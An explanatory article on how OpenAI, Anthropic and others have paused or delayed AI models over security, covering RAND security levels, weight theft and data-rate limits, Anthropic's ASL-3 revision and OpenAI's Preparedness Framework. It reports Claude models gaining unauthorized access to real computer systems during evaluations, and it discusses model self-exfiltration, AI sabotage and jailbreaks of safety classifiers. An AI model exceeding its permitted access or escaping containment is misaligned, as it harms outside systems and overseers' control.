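# When AI developers have delayed training or launches because security was not ready

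## What does it mean to delay an AI model because security is not ready?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Each has a safety framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous abilities in a model to the protections the company should have in place before proceeding. If a model develops one of these abilities before the matching protections are ready, the developer can stop a training run, keep its own staff from using a finished model, or postpone the launch.

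Companies and journalists often attribute these delays to "security", a word that covers quite different dangers. Thieves might copy the model, a customer might use it to plan an attack, or the model might get into computers it was never meant to reach during testing. This last danger led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training in 2026. A delay that helps with one danger may do nothing about the others, so it matters what the company postponed and which danger it feared.

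### Weights, and why theft is final

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into the model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but an expert might be able to infer it from the weights.

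Someone who steals the weights can also get around the developer's protections. The stolen copy does not include filters that run on the company's servers. It does keep the refusals that the company trained into the model, but the thief can train them away. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the likely result, in which an adversary removes the safeguards and distributes an unrestricted version at scale.

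The theft of a model's weights cannot be undone, because the thief has made a copy. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. A company can cancel a stolen password to end the thief's access, but a copied model keeps working on the thief's machines and those of anyone the thief shares it with.

RAND counted one earlier case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Neither was a conventional theft, since Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed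 said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The strongest argument for delaying before training starts is that an untrained model cannot be stolen, because its weights are still random numbers. Pausing halfway leaves a weaker but usable model on disk, because developers save copies as training proceeds. Even before training starts, a rival could steal the know-how for training the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how, unlike weights, is spread across source code, documents and people's heads rather than kept in one file that a company could lock away, and a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A rival who gets it still has to pay for the training, though.

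### The RAND security levels

RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, is the usual measure of protection against theft. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | The attacker it is meant to stop | One measure that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who try the same attack on everybody | Multifactor login |
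| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, the kind they can run more than 100 times a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
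| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations to which they give top priority | Stored weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside |

SL3 adds protection against insiders, which RAND's SL2 does not include even though RAND calls employees one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL4 adds protection against governments. From that level on, the measures start to get in the way of people's work, and some change how a company sets up its data centers. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly" thwart its attackers, while systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" theirs.

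In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led that work, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*), and a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now exists. The scale is inexact, as RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow a top state operation.

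Leading developers do not publicly state their security level, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, so outsiders have to infer it. The public evidence for 2025 consists mostly of promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers had committed to securing their weights against SL3 attackers, meaning cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Anthropic, whose ASL-3 protections have been in force since May 2025, is in the first group. The report also cited research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

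A more direct assessment came out in December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She also said that improving security by isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta).

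Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the method, and Reuters could not verify the story independently. But the objection has limited force because, as Faisal notes, Anthropic said in its own August 2026 risk report that its current protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of attacks, and that no frontier developer met that bar. The open question is therefore whether the two companies quite reach SL3, since nobody involved puts either of them at SL4.

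Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. In RAND's analysis, an intrusion like this is one step in an attack that must still reach the model's weights. The break-in is therefore evidence of weakness in OpenAI's general defenses, but it does less to establish the company's security level.

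### Weight security, containment and misuse safeguards

The RAND scale measures **weight security**, protection of the weights against theft. The cap on outgoing data at SL4 is a good example because it turns the size of the model against the thief. If a model takes up two terabytes and the only exit passes one megabyte per second, a complete copy needs about 23 days to get out, and somebody may notice. (RAND's experts argued over this one too. Some found it very useful and cheap, others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.)

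**Containment** keeps a model under training or test away from systems it is not meant to reach. The risk here is that the model will harm other people's computers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a faulty configuration in another company's test environment. Anthropic had deliberately left the models' cyber safeguards off for the evaluation, so containment depended heavily on that environment.

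Those switched-off safeguards belong to the third kind, **misuse safeguards**, which are the refusals and filters that stop users from getting dangerous help. They can fail while the weights stay safe. In spring 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks the key also opened Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological weapons questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Anthropic could not have cut off access if the weights had been stolen.

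Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, using "security" for preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models and "safeguards" for preventing their dangerous use. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list model weight security and sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off environment, as separate measures. However, a model that escaped its test environment might in principle copy its own weights to an outside machine, which would be both a containment failure and a loss of weights.

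### The points at which a developer can wait

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. A developer that delays pretraining has no new weights to protect, no new model to contain and nothing new for users to misuse. But its older models are as exposed as before, and a competitor may train a similar model in the meantime.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks, often with tools and code. The developer already has a substantial set of weights by then, so a pause offers only limited protection against theft. A thief would still get a model, but without the abilities that the rest of the training would have added. A pause during RL does much more to prevent containment failures, because the model acts repeatedly during this stage.

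A developer can delay letting its own staff use a model. This limits what a badly behaved model can do inside the company and reduces the number of people and programs with a path to the weights. RAND treats internal use as one of five settings in which weights need protection, along with training, research, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization's site.

A restricted release gives the finished model only to selected users, usually to prevent misuse. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, hoping to prevent a wave of cyberattacks on banks, power grids and hospitals, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some researchers doubted how much this would achieve because they thought smaller and openly available models could already do much of what Mythos did. Whether a restricted release also helps prevent theft depends on how users get access. The weights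 stay on the developer's servers if users send their questions there, but giving users a copy to run themselves adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

General release is the last stage a developer can delay. Delaying it gives the developer time to improve its filters and gives everyone else time to fix weaknesses that the model could find. It does little to prevent theft, because the weights are already on the company's servers. In August 2026, Anthropic had a model known only as Model 2. Its staff used the model heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), but the company had no plans to release it to outsiders (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The weights were still on the company's servers, where a spy could find them. Delaying release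 does offer some protection against theft, because a public launch may spread copies over more data centers. A launch also lets outsiders question the model at length and train an imitation on its answers, which RAND counts among the ways to steal a model.

All this changes if the developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of the weights after publishing them. A delay can therefore help only before publication.

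### Five questions for any delay

Developers also run late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a disappointing model. Five questions separate a security delay from the rest:

1. Did the developer stop something that was under way, or postpone something that was due?
2. Did it give security as the reason?
3. Which kind of security was it: weight security, containment or misuse safeguards?
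4. Did the developer choose to wait, or did someone make it wait?
5. How long did the wait last?

For Model 2, the answer to the first question is no, because Anthropic had not announced a launch that it could postpone. The second question is about the company's stated reason, which may not be its real or only reason. Companies also have a commercial incentive to say a model is too dangerous to release, because the claim is good advertising.

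OpenAI faced that accusation in 2019. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. In terms of the five questions, OpenAI chose to postpone the release of a model it had already trained, gave misuse as its reason, and waited almost nine months. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the precaution had worked or that it had been unnecessary. Two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so for the rest of the delay OpenAI was withholding something people could get elsewhere.

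The second case shows why the stated reason for a delay needs a separate question. In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed publishing the weights of a new model. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release from that month to later in the summer because the research team had achieved something unexpected. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, explaining that weights cannot be taken back once they are out. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. The first postponement had nothing to do with security, so only the second counts as a security delay. It was voluntary, concerned misuse, and lasted 25 days from the announcement, or about three weeks from the planned launch.

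In both cases OpenAI held back the weights because it feared what people would do with a model it planned to give them. The delays were therefore not about weight security, and theft mattered only because it would have ended them early.

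## What did Anthropic do when Claude Opus 4 neared its security threshold?

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of model weights. The company had promised to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready. It never announced a pause over Opus 4, and no public evidence suggests that the launch was delayed. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

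### The promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025), was in force when Claude Opus 4 launched. The relevant danger was that Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed the capability threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model above the threshold needed both the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse.

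Anthropic promised that if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply ASL-3.

If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic promised, "we will delete model weights", though it expected to do this only rarely.

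Under the pause rule, Anthropic would meanwhile track the abilities of models in pretraining. If one matched or passed the model that needed protection, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It would compare models by effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also promised to warn people inside the company that such pauses could happen, and to run exercises to prepare for them.

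A footnote limited this rule to the security of model weights. Once the Security Standard was in place, Anthropic could continue training even if its misuse safeguards were unfinished, though weak filters could still delay a launch.

Another footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the world's risk. If it did this, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The policy was also voluntary. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, TIME's Perrigo pointed out that the company judged its own compliance and would face no penalty for a breach except perhaps damage to its reputation.

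### Getting ready before the threshold

Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 protections well before Opus 4. In October 2024 it published a non-binding plan for them and said that many of the security measures were already in place. The plan included software controls on employees' computers and a requirement that a second person approve access to the model weights.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its weaker ASL-2 protections, which are meant to stop opportunistic thieves. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model was far enough below the CBRN threshold for those protections, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. The company concluded that one of its next models might cross the threshold. After the launch, it decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections whether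 or not tests showed the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in time, and it expected to make mistakes at first and need practice.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tested it told Anthropic that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, improved less and did not come near the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that in trials with novices Opus 4 had given significantly more help than Google searches or earlier models. He concluded only that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

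When Claude Opus 4 went on sale, Anthropic had not decided whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it could use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them. It had already ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic described all this as a precaution. That is a fair description of its decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when its policy did not call for stronger protections, but less so of the Opus 4 launch. By then the company was saying it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and its policy therefore required ASL-3. To launch Opus 4 under the old protections, Anthropic would have had to either finish its tests or break its policy.

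### The protections

The half of ASL-3 that addresses misuse relies mainly on classifiers, AI models that check each question and answer in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. At launch they covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably bypass a model's safeguards across a whole subject.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest to get past an earlier version of these filters. In the contest, 339 people succeeded on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent questions, so they may have been easier to beat.

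The security half consists of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic designed them around the stages of a theft: an attacker gets in, gains wider access, reaches the weights and copies them out.

An attack might start on an employee's laptop. Anthropic uses allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved. Ordinary antivirus software blocks programs already identified as harmful, so it can miss new ones. Anthropic says that allowlisting and monitoring software together have stopped less sophisticated malware. Allowlisting does little against an attacker who has an employee's password and uses approved programs.

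The attacker might instead tamper with the software that handles the weights. Anthropic now requires extra reviews for some changes to that code and gives named teams responsibility for the critical parts. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically, so nobody can pass off a change as a colleague's. To keep work moving, Anthropic has Claude help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

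An employee who wants access to the model weights needs two-party authorization. The employee logs in with a physical security key and writes down a reason, and a second person must approve the request. Access expires automatically after a limited time. A hacker who takes over one account still needs a second person's approval. Anthropic had been recommending this control since July 2023. It depends on the second person paying attention, and it fails if the two are working together.

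The last barrier is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic described most of its other controls as established practice at security-conscious companies, but this one as more specific to protecting weights. The October 2024 plan did not include this limit.

At launch, Anthropic was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which means some people or systems could get around them. It did not say how many. Anthropic had expected that meeting the standard would require 5 to 10% of its employees, and it counted 5.2% in security and related jobs. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The standard required only plans to audit the security program, so Anthropic could meet it before anyone had audited the finished version.

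### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs to copy the weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. Anthropic has published neither number, so any example has to assume both. Copying the two-terabyte model used earlier would take from about half an hour to more than three weeks, depending on the limit. A thief could shorten that time by first storing each weight less precisely, which can cut a model to perhaps a quarter of its size but reduces its quality somewhat.

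| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Shrunken copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

At the top of the table, the theft is over before anybody could react, while at the bottom the defenders have days to respond, and only if somebody is watching. The limit does not stop a theft by itself, but it allows time for an alarm to go off and for staff or software to cut the connection.

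A low limit can be practical because a language model's ordinary output is small. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so one megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens per second, far more than any single user could read. Moving a model to a new data center or copying research data is much harder under such a limit. A thief who used only a tenth of the limit to hide in normal traffic would need about 231 days to make the full copy.

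In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. It expected to lower the permitted rates "over time" until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before someone noticed. By its own account, then, the limits were not yet that low when Opus 4 launched. Setting them had already been useful, though, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

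### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 security is supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most would-be thieves, including politically motivated hackers, organized criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to invent new methods of attack. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to the harm such attackers could already do. Perrigo reported at the launch that the company still considered itself vulnerable to nation-states.

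On May 14, Anthropic changed how the standard applied to its own employees. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force since March 31, committed the company to controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which suggests a trained spy or somebody working for one.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promises protection only against "basic" insiders, defined as people who have neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or who "can request" it for a limited time, is a "sophisticated" insider and outside the standard. The word now describes a person's permissions, not skill, so an angry engineer who works with the weights would count as sophisticated even with no experience of spying.

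Anthropic made the change in a footnote. The list of attackers in the main text included "internal employees" both before and after the change. Anthropic called it "a minor revision" on its public page of policy updates and explained it in a changelog at the end of the policy.

The revised standard requires less than RAND's SL3, which includes protection against disgruntled employees. Anthropic's controls may have gone further than its standard. Two-party authorization applies to the employees who can request access and makes theft harder for any of them acting alone.

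### The objection and Anthropic's reasons

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research objected the day after the launch in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025). He welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could access them, and he guessed that a large share of the technical staff might have access.

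Greenblatt also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers typically break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's defenses could not stop an employee from stealing the weights, he doubted that they could stop a criminal group using that employee's account, and they were still supposed to stop criminal groups. Two-party authorization partly addresses this, since one hijacked account should not be enough to steal the weights, but how much it helps depends on how many exceptions remained.

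Anthropic had argued in its changelog that the danger at the CBRN threshold came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights, and that the few employees capable of stealing them did not change the risk much. A second capability threshold, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher, also called for ASL-3 security. The company said the main worry there was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

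The first argument is reasonable for the attacker Anthropic had in mind. An amateur terrorist is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer and would find it easier to look for a jailbreak. But a single employee could put the weights online and give everybody a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared. The launch also made jailbreaks much harder, and every improvement in the filters makes theft more attractive by comparison.

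On the second threshold, Greenblatt replied that a rival that stole a model able to do research could use it to speed up its own AI development. This concern did not yet apply to Opus 4. Even in February 2026, Anthropic judged that the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, though it added that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

### Did the launch wait for the protections?

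The evidence suggests that Anthropic prepared the protections early so that they would be ready for the launch. Soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to build them for its next most advanced model. The company was still finalizing them when Kaplan spoke to Perrigo earlier in May. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said. "We're trying to be proactively prepared." Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, and Anthropic argued that its policy gave it a financial reason to finish the safety work on time, because it might otherwise be unable to sell a new model.

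In the policy that replaced this one in 2026, Anthropic claimed that the RSP had succeeded as a "forcing function", meaning that it put pressure on staff to get protections done. On that view, a pause would have been a sign of poor planning, and the absence of one shows that the threat of a pause worked.

Anthropic may still have held Opus 4 back for a week or two without telling anyone, if the model was ready in early May and the security was not. It has not published the date it finished training the model, the launch date it first planned, or the day its executives approved the ASL-3 measures. But there is no public evidence that it stopped or postponed anything, so on the public record Opus 4 is an example of a developer preparing its security rather than delaying a model.

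The protections may have been ready on time only because Anthropic had lowered the requirement. The activation report quotes the standard from version 2.2, so the company publicly assessed itself against the revised text. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it still had to improve protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". Greenblatt asked why the company would have changed the requirement if it could already meet the old one. If it could not, it may have broken its policy between the day it realized that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 and May 14, when the change took effect.

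Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep up. It might also have concluded only after May 14 that it could not rule out the threshold, although that would have left very little time before the launch. Anthropic had admitted small failures to follow the policy before. In 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It has reported no such failure over ASL-3 security. The timing gives good reason to suspect a breach but does not establish one.

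Anthropic had dropped another promise before launching Opus 4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of the next danger, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company launched Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4. The policy's changelog shows that on March 31, about seven weeks before the launch, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the tests in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

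An Anthropic spokesperson rejected Obsolete's suggestion that the company could change its commitments at will. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. This process makes a careless change less likely, but everyone involved belongs to Anthropic or to a body it created, and the process did not prevent a change eight days before a launch.

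With ASL-3 security in place, Anthropic could keep training stronger models until one reached a threshold that called for ASL-4. The next pause would therefore depend on a standard that the company had not yet written. In version 2.2, Anthropic said only that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states and that details would come later.

### Did Anthropic meet the standard?

Outsiders cannot test this directly, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a detailed challenge in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued that a model is only as safe as the data centers in which it runs. Claude's weights were already in many Amazon and Google data centers and were about to be in Microsoft's. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had promised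 to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to steal Claude, he argued, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent one could probably get the weights out. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He still complained because Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try.

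Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere its models ran, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said instead that the May 14 change put the threat outside the standard. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who had been given access.

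Habryka found this reading strained. He estimated that it would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the standard, while he and others he had asked had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky, who was defending the change for Anthropic, doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He later wrote, six months after the change, that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with such authorization. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

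Another participant challenged the technical argument. Amazon designs its cloud servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic's paper on the subject called for measures that were not yet standard in data centers. Neither side had tested the machines that held Claude. Habryka's post gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic had thought through what it promised, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have taken the weights.

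The disputed security reviews of December 2026, which put Anthropic at or just below SL3, are a second indication of whether it met ASL-3. The two standards belong to different scales, but both are meant to stop organized criminals, terrorists and industrial spies. Anthropic could still have met ASL-3, as revised in May 2025, if it fell short of SL3 only in its protection against its own employees. If it fell short against criminals or corporate spies, it also failed to meet ASL-3, the standard under which it had launched Opus 4.

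## What does OpenAI's framework require before a model may be developed or released?

OpenAI's rules broadly resemble Anthropic's. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until protections sufficiently reduce the danger. A model that reaches Critical needs protections during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. Both thresholds require protection against theft, but OpenAI does not say which attackers the protection must stop. It also does not promise to pause training if security for a High model is not ready.

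### High and Critical

The framework covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that might lead to harm on that scale.

| Ability | A High model can | Required at High | A Critical model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
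| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for outside release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
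| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Do AI research better than any human scientist, or keep progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

The security controls protect the company's systems, including model weights, against intruders and insiders. The safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, include containment, monitoring, and training the model to behave well.

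OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before release, but it wrote that a High model needs "appropriate security controls" while still in development. The earlier deadline makes sense because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. If the controls are late, OpenAI has broken its own rule, but it has promised only to hold back the launch, not to pause development.

OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standard, before building any of the safeguards or controls. Other passages mostly rule this out by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written a Critical standard. It said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before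 it did.

### Who decides

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its protections. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Outside experts may advise but have no vote.

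These arrangements have changed little since the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was published in December 2023. Under both versions, the advisory group is supposed to favor steps that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that pausing deployment or development might be necessary, but only as a last resort.

The 2023 version also made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for testing models and sending a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The 2025 version doesn't include this team when it describes who makes decisions. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

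### What changed after 2023

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without protections and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with protections was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore still release a model with dangerous abilities if protections brought its score down to medium.

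In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, which came from running the same ability tests on the protected model. It called this practice "flawed" and now judges each safeguard separately. There is a good argument for the change, because a model that has learned to refuse the test questions may score low even if a determined user can get around the refusals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the update as bringing "stronger requirements". The new test is more demanding in principle, but it depends more on the company's judgment because it replaces a fixed cap on the score with the question of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

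OpenAI also changed when it tests models. In 2023 it promised to test them before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version ties most tests to planned deployments, including internal ones. OpenAI will test a model partway through training if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous before release. The timing matters because OpenAI can keep its promise to halt at Critical only if it notices during training that a model has reached that level.

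The 2023 version was shorter on theft but explained the purpose of security more clearly. By the time a model reached high risk, OpenAI would harden its security to stop anyone from escaping its safeguards by stealing the model. It might restrict access to a short list of named people, and protect its training secrets as well as the weights. In an example about a highly persuasive model, the likely thieves included foreign disinformation groups. In another, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the critical level for hacking within six months, so it stops training the model until protections are in place and secures it against "all newly relevant actors". OpenAI was meant to consider who might want a particular model and defend it against them. The 2025 version does not include these examples.

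OpenAI's 2023 framework included a threshold that depended directly on security. A model counted as critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems under the security then in place, so better security could have brought the same model back below the threshold. In 2025 OpenAI dropped this threshold and put autonomous replication on a list of dangers that need more research before it sets thresholds for them. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

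A third version has been on the way since August 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, still using the April 2025 definition. OpenAI had expected to make the update before reaching Critical but apparently did not, and it does not appear to have published one by early December.

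OpenAI has since published two other documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has its own section on security and explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and misuse safeguards for outside release.

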